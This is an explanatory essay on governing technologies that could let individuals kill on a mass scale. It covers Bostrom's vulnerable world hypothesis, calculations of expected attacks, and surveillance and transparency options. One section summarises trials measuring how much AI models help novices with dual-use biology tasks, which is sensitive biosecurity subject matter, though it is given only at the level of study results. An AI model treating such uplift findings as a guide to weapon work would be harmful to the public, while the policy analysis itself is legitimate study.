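# How to govern a technology that would let individuals kill on a mass scale

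## The problem of a weapon that anyone could build

A mass-casualty technology is a device, method or design that lets one person, or a small group without a state's resources, kill thousands of people or more. The most destructive weapons have so far belonged to states, and the arrangements that restrain their use (treaties, inspections, the threat of retaliation) depend on there being only a few owners, each with a great deal to lose. Since about 2000, some technologists, lawyers and philosophers have asked how much of that restraint would remain if millions of people had such weapons. Nobody has yet found a technology that would make this possible. These writers disagree about whether somebody will, and about which institutions could then keep people from using it.

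### Easy nukes

The standard thought experiment comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". A bomb built on that principle turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom supposes instead that it had needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, arranged in a certain way, which raises the question of what anyone could have done about it.

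Szilard's first thought would be secrecy. Few other physicists would stop publishing if he asked them to without saying why, but explaining would spread the idea to the people best able to act on it. Meanwhile, physics would keep advancing, and after some years an inventive student could work out what once took a genius.

Suppose he gets further, and with Einstein's help persuades the American government to forbid nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. The government cannot explain the ban without giving the secret away, so it has to defend the ban legally and politically without its best argument. Universities close their physics departments, and some of the displaced physicists work out what was so dangerous. A few of them tell colleagues to show that they are in the know, and someone who thinks the ban foolish publishes the secret on principle. Bostrom makes the general point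 that if each of n people has an independent chance p of revealing a secret, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. With 500 people and a one per cent chance each, it exceeds 99 per cent. Even if the Americans kept the secret perfectly, a physicist elsewhere could still discover the same thing independently.

The remaining option is to control the materials. No government could do away with metal, since civilisation depends on it. It could ban glass and confiscate existing panes, but fragments would remain scattered across the landscape for a long time, and some people would hide batteries before the police could seize them. Bostrom thinks people would be willing to try only after a few cities had been destroyed, and that nihilists, extortionists and people curious to see what would happen would destroy many more. His optimistic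 version ends with abandoned cities, no electricity, informers, constant raids and execution on the spot for possessing the materials. In the pessimistic version, society breaks up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble one.

The story is a counterfactual and proves nothing about the real world, but it does isolate the scarcity of one kind of material as the real world's protection. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom reports no known case of a non-state group having one. Treaties and anti-proliferation work deserve part of the credit, but they had a scarce material to control.

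### What makes a world vulnerable

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is more than double the combined share killed by the two world wars and the 1918 influenza.

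The default condition is the present one, and it has three features. First, states cannot reliably detect and stop someone who is still preparing a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population abhors. Second, no global mechanism reliably solves coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives vary widely. Most actors look after their own money, status and comfort, but a few would act to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom calls this group the apocalyptic residual, and guesses that it plausibly exceeds one person in a million.

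Bostrom defines a Type-1 vulnerability as a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, given limited preventive policing, weak global governance and the wide range of human motives, the few people willing to destroy civilisation would very probably devastate it. His other types can arise from ordinary motives. In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors, usually states, have strong incentives to do something catastrophic, as they would if whoever launched a nuclear first strike could expect to escape retaliation. In Type-2b, a great many actors each do slight damage for private gain and the total is ruinous, as in a much worse version of global warming. In Type-0, well-meaning and well-coordinated people cause a catastrophe by accident because a technology has a hidden flaw. A weapon that anyone could build belongs to Type-1, where the usual methods of statecraft are much less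 effective. More peaceable governments in two or three countries would greatly reduce a Type-2a danger, but they would not stop an individual from building a weapon out of common materials.

Threatening punishment works little better. A harsher penalty or a better chance of capture will deter an extortionist who hopes to spend the money, but the residual is defined as people who would go ahead even if they expected to suffer severely for it. Bostrom therefore holds that deterrence would be inadequate for a sufficiently destructive technology even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator. Such certainty is also unrealistic. The legal scholar Benjamin Wittes pointed out in *Innovation's Darker Future* (2010), a Brookings Institution paper, that American investigators took seven years to attribute the anthrax letters of 2001, and that people still disputed the answer. In the scenario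 that opens his paper, the attacker is dead and buried before anybody notices an attack.

Bostrom describes how even a small share of people willing to attack could do great harm, if attacks were either very easy to carry out or very destructive. The expected death toll is roughly the number of people able to mount an attack, multiplied by the share of them who would try, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the deaths from each success, so it can be enormous even when few would try.

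Bostrom's example of ease is "very easy nukes", in which anybody could make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. One person could hardly destroy civilisation this way, because they would have to build hundreds of bombs and carry them undetected to hundreds of cities. But if everyone had the ability, hundreds of people would each destroy a city without coordinating. In a "moderately easy" case, five semi-skilled people would have to work for a year to produce one bulky device of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this might fall short of a Type-1 vulnerability, since most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist group would become far more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same effort produces a biological agent that could kill billions in a single release. He expects civilisation to last only a few years in this case under present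 institutions, because one success anywhere is enough. Controls that stopped nine in ten attackers would therefore save many cities from kitchen-sink bombs, but could still leave billions dead from a biological release.

### Where the idea came from

Bostrom defined the worry, but it is older than his paper. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), published in *Wired*, Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued that the new century's weapons would differ in kind from the last one's. Nuclear bombs had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programmes had tended to need large-scale facilities. Joy thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, and that their products might copy themselves. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction"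 and feared that individuals and small groups would be able to cause it.

Wittes saw this as a problem of government. He observed that American law had treated dangerous technologies in two opposite ways, making gun possession a constitutional right and nuclear weapons a total state monopoly. What he called technologies of mass empowerment, with biotechnology as his main case, fit neither model. They were developed publicly for peaceful purposes, using materials that are neither scarce nor expensive, and research that cures a disease is hard to separate from research that could cause one. A government must treat its own citizens, and everyone else's, as possible strategic threats. Wittes was not sure that any solution exists, and he called the available responses "intrusive, oppressive, and unlikely to do much good". In a shorter essay for the Hoover Institution, he wrote that one reason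 for hope is that the same technologies empower far more people who would defend against an attack than people who would mount one.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*, asks whether a deep enough understanding of nature will eventually make it trivial for an individual to build something that threatens civilisation. He calls such things recipes for ruin, meaning simple, easily implementable but catastrophic technologies. He had spent his career trying to speed up science, and the question has made him doubt whether that was wise.

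A reader may find all this fanciful. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes an opposing view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are. Nielsen did not frame it as the strict negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, and other positions lie between the two. He suspects that most people who work on advanced technology assume the friendly view without having argued for it.

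The most obvious argument against the possibility of such a weapon is that centuries of invention have not destroyed humanity. A related argument is that if a catastrophic reaction were easy to set off, chance would have set it off long ago. Nielsen answers that random processes work through the possible arrangements of matter extremely slowly, while someone who understands the physics can go straight to the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains under a thin inert skin. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire and would think the idea absurd, until their chemists learned enough to start one that consumed everything in its path. Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry. The example shows that a world can be vulnerable despite a long record without catastrophe, but it gives no reason to think that ours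 is.

A better argument for the friendly view is that societies respond to threats, and have generally responded more strongly to worse ones. They responded to the hole in the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol, for example. Nielsen grants this and thinks it will keep working for most inventions. But he doubts that institutions would respond fast enough to a simple recipe for such a weapon, which could spread as quickly as a web page.

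Bostrom regards his vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. That seems about right, and it is a weaker claim than one might draw from the thought experiment. By February 2026, in *Which Future?*, Nielsen had come to think the true-or-false framing unhelpful. He prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time, with given technologies and institutions. This makes vulnerability a matter of degree, which governments can try to reduce.

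### What might qualify

No recipe for ruin is known, as Nielsen (2025) acknowledges in *ASI existential risk* before discussing candidates. One is an easily built nuclear weapon, but the main obstacle is still getting fissile material, which the nuclear states control fairly well. Another is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules of life, which some scientists think would escape ordinary immune defences.

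Writers on the subject most often discuss engineered pathogens. Making one depends more on knowledge than on rare materials, and it spreads by itself, which are the two properties that worried Joy. In *Which Future?* Nielsen judges that bioengineering has put world-changing destruction "plausibly" within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost than before. This is still some way short of Bostrom's kitchen-sink scenario, because a smaller actor may still be a skilled team with money, and Nielsen found biologists sharply divided over how soon AI models will be able to design organisms to order.

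AI matters to this argument mainly because it could give people skills they lack. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026) lists misuse by small actors, chiefly through biological and cyber weapons, among the main risks of powerful AI. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial stake in how governments treat such systems. Nielsen argues that apocalyptic groups have usually been incompetent, and that very capable AI could change this. In the early 1990s, the leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo moved from predicting the end of the world to trying to bring it about. The cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some of them trained scientists, but its chemical and biological attacks killed dozens of people, far fewer than it intended.

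### Four options and three tests

If such a technology did appear, four kinds of institution might keep people from using it. Transparency would make the actions of possible attackers visible, either to the state alone or to everyone, in which case the public could also watch the state. Someone could then intervene while an attack was still being prepared. Centralised regulation would give one public authority, national or international, the power to license, inspect and stop dangerous activity. Oligopoly would leave the technology with a few firms or states, which would decide who may use it. Coordination among researchers would act earliest, with scientists, journals and funders agreeing not to pursue or publish certain work.

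Bostrom's paper discusses versions of all four. He emphasizes intensive surveillance and strong global governance most, suggests in passing that a few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA as a service, and calls past attempts at scientific self-censorship half-hearted.

Three tests apply to each option. The first is whom it reaches. Szilard's circle of friends did not include the student abroad who would have the same idea, and a licensing office covers only the laboratories in its own country, and perhaps only those that apply. The second is how reliably it stops attacks by the people it does reach. The reliability needed rises steeply with the harm a single attack can do. The third is how it could be abused, since officials could turn it on their opponents and firms could use it to shut out competitors. Bostrom does not discuss this test much. He writes that his paper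 says "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of stronger policing and global governance, partly because he thinks people already know them well, and he warns readers not to take the omission as a sign that the objections are weak.

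## How reliable control would have to be

Any control on a mass-casualty technology would let some attacks through. A short formula gives the number to expect:

expected successful attacks = N × q × s × (1 − c)

N is the number of people with access to the technology, and q is the share of them who would try to use it for mass killing. s is the chance that an attempt works technically, and c is the share of attempts that somebody stops in time.

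### Eight thousand attempts

Bostrom thinks the apocalyptic residual plausibly exceeds one person in a million. Suppose it is exactly that, all 8 billion people have access, and every attempt that was not stopped would succeed. Then 8,000 people would try, and a control that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would leave eight successful attacks. The table extends this calculation, and its last column gives the chance that at least one attack succeeds. If the attempts are independent, that chance is about 1 − e^(−E), where E is the expected number of successes.

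| Share of attempts stopped | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 8 | 99.97% |
| 99.99% | 0.8 | 55% |
| 99.999% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008 | 0.8% |

With a pathogen that could kill billions, even one release would be too many. To keep the chance of a release below one per cent, the authorities could miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000.

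Restricting access can be as effective as very good policing. If only 30,000 specialists could use the technology, the expected number of attempts would fall to 0.03, so there would be about a 3 per cent chance that any of them would try, even without policing. Cutting the number of people with access from 8 billion to 30,000 has the same effect as a police force that misses only one attempt in about 270,000. This is the best argument for licensing and for oligopoly, but it holds only while nobody else can use the technology.

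All of these numbers depend on q, which nobody has measured. If the true share were one in 100 million, 80 people would try, and the same control, stopping 99.9 per cent of attempts, would leave an expected 0.08 successes. Bostrom expects that after one attack everybody would know that such a thing was possible, which would make others more likely to try. Attempts are also not independent, because attackers who learn of a gap in the control can all use it. A system that stops 99.9 per cent of attempts on average might therefore stop every attempt for years and then fail to stop any for a week.

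### Halving the number of attackers

Bostrom thinks that lowering q by persuading or treating the people who would otherwise attack would achieve surprisingly little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities (technologies with which a few malicious people would probably devastate civilisation) by only about 5 or 10 per cent.

Let K be the number of attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Nobody knows K for a technology that does not exist yet, so Bostrom spreads his uncertainty roughly evenly over orders of magnitude, so that K is as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. A Type-1 vulnerability by definition has enough attackers to devastate civilisation, so K is at most the number of attackers. Halving that number saves civilisation only if K lies between the new number and the old one, an interval of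 log₁₀ 2, or 0.30, orders of magnitude. If the whole range of K covers three orders of magnitude, halving helps in 0.30/3, or 10 per cent, of cases. If it covers six, halving helps in 5 per cent.

In Bostrom's illustration, a technology might let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, with roughly equal probability. His threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people. Reaching it would take 1,200 attackers who killed a million each, or two who killed a billion each, so K, the number of attackers needed, covers about three orders of magnitude. If there were 8,000 attackers, halving them would not prevent devastation in any of these cases, because 4,000 is still more than 1,200. Halving would prevent it only if each attacker could kill between 150,000 and 300,000 people. The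 5 to 10 per cent figure is therefore an average over uncertainty about K, and it depends heavily on the range one assumes.

By the same arithmetic, a control that stops half of the attackers reduces the risk of devastation by 5 to 10 per cent. Stopping 90 per cent cuts their number tenfold and reduces the risk by 17 to 33 per cent, and stopping 99.9 per cent reduces it by 50 to 100 per cent. If Bostrom's assumption is right, each additional nine of reliability helps about as much as the one before, until the reduction covers the whole range of possible attacker numbers. A mediocre control would give little protection, but improving one beyond 99 per cent would still help.

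The argument so far concerns the chance of devastation. Deaths short of that fall in proportion to the number of people with the weapon, so half as many people with kitchen-sink bombs would destroy about half as many cities. Bostrom also makes an exception for the first years of a new technology, when perhaps only staff in a particular kind of laboratory could use it. Screening job applicants more closely could then reduce the risk substantially. In the example with 30,000 specialists, halving the share who intend an attack would halve the chance of an attempt, from 3 per cent to 1.5 per cent.

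### Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters

So far s has been 1, meaning that every attempt works. Real attackers have succeeded much less often, even when well funded. The cult Aum Shinrikyo had hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have died. In one case the anthrax was a vaccine strain harmless to people. But the cult's attack on the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in March 1995 killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands.

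Nobody stopped Aum's biological attacks. The Japanese authorities learned what they had been only after the subway attack, so in the formula c was zero and only a low s protected Tokyo. The case is good evidence that a determined group can fail at biology, but it gives little reason to think the police would have caught Aum if it had been competent.

In 2001, somebody in the United States posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory, and that he had acted alone. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A committee of the National Research Council found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. Whoever sent the letters clearly had the skill to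 kill with anthrax. But the notes inside told the recipients to take penicillin, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

In each case, either the ability or the intent to kill on a mass scale seems to have been missing. Aum wanted to kill millions but could not make its biological weapons work, while the sender of the letters had the ability but apparently did not want to. Two cases cannot show that this is generally true, and a weapon that was easy to make would remove the obstacle that stopped Aum.

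The letters also make the figure of 0.03 less reassuring. If the FBI was right, the attacker came from a small group of specialists with official access to the material, a group in which the formula predicts almost no attackers. One explanation is that far more people are willing to kill a few strangers than to kill millions. Another is that access itself creates motives. The FBI suggested that Ivins feared for the anthrax vaccine programme he worked on. Either way, q for specialists may differ from q for everyone else.

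### Hanson's doubt

Joy and Wittes thought that technology was steadily giving individuals more destructive power. The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he listed the usual examples (guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking and financial crashes) and wrote that nobody had yet shown him a data series with such a trend for any of them.

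He quotes two people who had examined whether individuals can kill more people than they once could. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people then than 200 or 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, plotted a standard index of weapons' lethality over time and found that it rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

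This fits the record of Aum, and those who think the danger is growing should answer it. A reader of Hanson's post replied that a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to build, and that many Soviet weapons were poorly guarded after 1991. A more general answer is that Bostrom's hypothesis concerns an invention that would break the trend. Figures on deaths per bomb up to 1944 would not have predicted Hiroshima. But this answer makes the hypothesis hard to test against any past data.

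Hanson also worries that extreme scenarios may make bad policy, just as lawyers say that hard cases make bad law. For every unlikely catastrophe that seems to call for more government, one can imagine another that calls for less, and it is very hard to weigh them against each other. He also suspects that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites policymakers' response to fears about nanotechnology. He would rather improve governance in general. That is sensible advice, but it is too general for a government deciding what to do about a particular technology that is becoming easier to use. That government would need to know whether ordinary people's chances of success are rising.

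### Does AI supply the missing skill?

Since about 2023, researchers have tried to measure this for AI and biology, and their trials come closest to the data Hanson asked for. They test for "uplift", or how much better people do with an AI model than with the internet alone. Most of the trials take place entirely at a computer, and their results differ greatly from those of trials in a laboratory.

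Early tests found that AI models gave little advantage. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically insignificant advantage in accuracy over the internet. In an exercise by the research organisation RAND, teams with a model produced attack plans about as viable as those of teams without one.

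Newer models have helped much more with work on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices questions and computing tasks from eight test sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no scientific background, and each alternated between using large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and did the programming tasks, each under one condition. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four test sets where a comparison was possible, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which somewhat favoured the novices. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which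 suggests that people had not yet learned to use them well.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result for writing laboratory instructions. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives non-experts who used AI 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who used only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

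The evidence is more mixed on planning an attack, which involves more than biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a large study at Amazon of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. People with little training wrote plans with or without a model, and experts graded the plans without knowing which group had produced them. Some participants drafted a plan without the model and then revised it with the model, so that the researchers could separate help with revising a plan from help with writing one. The plans sometimes earned expert-level ratings for the quality of their instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material advantage from the model only in the radiological domain.

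Aum failed at laboratory work, and a good score on a test does not necessarily carry over to the laboratory. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether this kind of knowledge helps novices in the laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the companies' filters for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless,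 and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI having more than doubled the success rate or cut it by three quarters. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Afterwards Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

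These percentages are not values of s. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask anyone to put the steps together, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not. On the other hand, the trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a similar trial with 2026 models.

A reanalysis suggests that newer models might have done better. In the original data, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials for one task appeared to have chosen the right ones, yet only 12 completed it, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that 27 had used the wrong combination of materials in their last attempt and four more had used the wrong method.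 Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 did, or 41 per cent. Choosing the materials was computer work, and the models had often given bad advice about it. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. The other participants would probably have had a lower success rate even with the right materials and method, because those who chose correctly may also have been the most capable. Still, the reanalysis weakens the case that a lack of hands-on skill was the only barrier.

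AISI reports that in its internal studies novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks when they had an AI model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier use and success in the one task where they looked for it.

Biologists disagree about how much protection tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by practice, still provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from their own laboratory experience that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, and that relying on inexperience is a weak security strategy. One result from the trial supports them. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, but 55 per cent of the novices with only the internet succeeded at it. Almost everyone failed at the harder steps, however, and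 far fewer people finished than experts and practised forecasters had predicted in a survey, where they expected success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without.

Even if novices improve a lot, the overall danger might not rise in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The formula gives roughly the same result if novices account for a quarter of the present risk. The 2026 review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, since they can ask better questions and recognise bad answers. There are fewer of them, but their s starts higher. A lab trial of such people would probably be more informative than another trial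 of novices.

The evidence shows that AI has made biological knowledge much easier to find and organise, but it is too weak to show how much AI helps in the laboratory. The heads of several leading AI companies expect the barrier to misuse to weaken. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that they joined scientists in an open letter asking the US Congress to require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

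### Who would want to

None of these trials provides evidence about q. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that Bostrom says little about who belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the group of would-be destroyers. Its membership changes, as that of the richest one per cent does, and Ćirković asks which experiences bring somebody into it.

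Ćirković's own answer is that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of them. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites an alien civilisation to invade the Earth. He therefore recommends supplementing Bostrom's proposals with deradicalisation and resistance to totalitarian movements. He also wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that they can identify those that would devastate civilisation and avoid developing them, though such a map would also be useful to an attacker.

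Bostrom's halving argument is an obvious reply. If one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe, deradicalising half of the potential attackers barely helps, and it is hard to imagine a programme that reaches all of them. The claim about totalitarianism also needs better evidence than a novel. Aum recruited its members in a democracy. Ćirković uses the word broadly enough to cover totalitarian ideologies as well as regimes, so the cult might count, but a definition that broad makes the claim difficult to refute. His question is still a good one, because knowing how people come to want mass destruction would help to screen staff while a technology is confined to a few laboratories, and would help the police know whom to look for.

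Ćirković's most important point is that control can affect intent. He fears that expanded surveillance and policing, even if well meant, would radicalise more people. A system that stopped 99 per cent of attempts but drove ten times as many people to make them would leave a tenth of the original attacks, rather than the hundredth expected if the number of attempts stayed the same. Nobody has measured whether surveillance has such an effect, and it presumably depends on who is watching and how they use what they see.

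## Transparency: watching possible attackers, and watching the watchers

Transparency can mean surveillance, in which only the state can see what possible attackers are doing, or reciprocal transparency, in which everyone can see this and the public also watches the state. Both can work even if the weapon requires no scarce materials or secret knowledge, as when it can be made from glass, metal and a battery.

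### The High-tech Panopticon

The best-known picture of full surveillance is the "High-tech Panopticon" in Bostrom's paper, named after an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could see into every cell. In this vignette, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.

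If something looks suspicious, the software sends the feed to a monitoring station, where an officer watches, listens and decides what to do. The officer can ask the wearer through the tag for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a drone or a police unit. The police may arrest someone who ignores repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only in places with fixed sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

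Bostrom adds safeguards. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers. In one variant, the software sends an anonymised clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities receive the full feed only if at least ten of them think it needs a closer look. In another, only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tag. He chose the tag's Orwellian name to remind readers of everything such a system could do.

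According to Bostrom, how well this would work depends on how long an attack takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether an observer could tell them apart from lawful activity. The system would have many chances to detect a device that takes five people a year to build, but very few to detect a bomb that one person assembles in an afternoon from household objects. Bostrom thinks states that made full use of today's technology could plausibly deal with a considerable share of Type-1 vulnerabilities. Encryption would not help a plotter much, because the tag would record the screen and keyboard.

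The system would also have to cover nearly everyone. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, an attacker would need only one country without tags. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Making it comply would take international inspections, which come under centralised regulation.

Bostrom writes that if monitoring one person for a year came to cost about $140, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For today's population of about 8.3 billion, that would be about $1.16 trillion a year, or about 0.97 per cent of 2026 world GDP, which is roughly $120 trillion at market exchange rates. The same calculation for 2019, with 7.7 billion people and a GDP of about $88 trillion, gives 1.2 per cent, so Bostrom was probably adjusting GDP for price differences between countries. With that adjustment, the share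 today would be a little over half a per cent. At $140 per person, the system would cost less than half of what the world spends on its armed forces.

The $140 is the weakest part of this estimate because nobody has built such a system. It comes to 38 cents a day for the device, the connection, the processing of a day's video and the staff. The tag would also take at least an eighth of the average income in low-income countries, which the World Bank defines as those with annual income per person below roughly $1,100, so richer countries would presumably have to pay. Bostrom thinks the system might save money overall because it would nearly eliminate many kinds of crime.

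### A thousand suspects for every plotter

Accuracy is a harder problem than cost. Suppose a country of 100 million people contains 100 plotters, matching Bostrom's guess of one in a million for the apocalyptic residual. A detector catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would find 99 plotters and flag about 100,000 innocent people, or about 1,000 for each plotter.

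The cause is the rarity of plotters, and a better detection rate barely helps. Even a detector that caught all 100 would still flag 1,000 innocent people for each of them. What matters is the share of innocent people it flags:

| Innocent people wrongly flagged | Innocent suspects per plotter |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 0.01% | about 100 |
| 0.001% | about 10 |

Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, though he does not say this would be right. He also mentions that a state might detain anyone whom unreliable indicators gave more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city. Among people at that threshold, there would be 99 innocent people for each plotter. The detector in the example would flag about ten times as many innocent people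 per plotter. To meet that 1 per cent standard, it could flag at most one innocent person in 10,000.

A flag can lead to a check rather than prison, as in the vignette, where an officer looks at the feed and perhaps asks a question. If officers cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people flagged and 1 per cent of the plotters, about 1,000 innocent people and 98 plotters would remain under suspicion, or roughly ten to one. This is a strong argument for human review, but it assumes that the officers and the software make independent mistakes, and a plotter whose preparations look like cooking may fool both.

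The second check also let one more plotter go. Together, the two checks stop 98 of the 100 plotters, but for a pathogen that could kill a billion people, they would need to miss no more than one in 800,000. Any filter that spares innocent people will also free some guilty ones, so a state determined to miss nobody would have to accept more false alarms.

The example also treats the detector as running once, whereas a tag would run all day. If it wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people each day, and the errors were independent, about 30 per cent of the population would come under suspicion at least once a year. Even so, only about 2,100 officers working eight-hour shifts could review 100,000 clips a day at ten minutes each. In Bostrom's variant with citizen reviewers, each person in the country would watch one clip about every ten days.

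Nobody knows whether software could reach even these error rates. Developers would have few examples to train it on, because very few people have ever prepared to kill on a mass scale.

### Brin's two cities

False alarms are worse if the people who investigate them answer to nobody. *The Transparent Society* (1998), by the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin, describes two cities with cameras on every lamp post. In the first, the pictures go to the police. In the second, any citizen can view any camera, for example to check a dark street before walking down it. The second city keeps cameras out of many indoor places, but police headquarters has them, so the public can watch the officers at work.

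Brin thought that cheap cameras would spread regardless of the law, and that privacy rules would mostly stop ordinary people from seeing what the powerful could see anyway. He therefore wanted reciprocal transparency, in which ordinary people and the powerful can watch each other. Steve Mann, Jason Nolan and Barry Wellman later called a related idea "sousveillance", meaning watching from below.

The security expert Bruce Schneier replied in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, a 2008 column for *Wired*. He argued that the value of information depends on how much power its holder already has. A police officer who sees someone's identity card can look up their record and detain them, while a person who sees the officer's card learns a name but can do little with it. Equal disclosure therefore doesn't make the two parties equal, and may widen the gap between them. Schneier concluded that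 governments should be more open than citizens. Brin answered that he too was mainly concerned with power, and that citizens have restrained the powerful far more by exposing them than by hiding from them.

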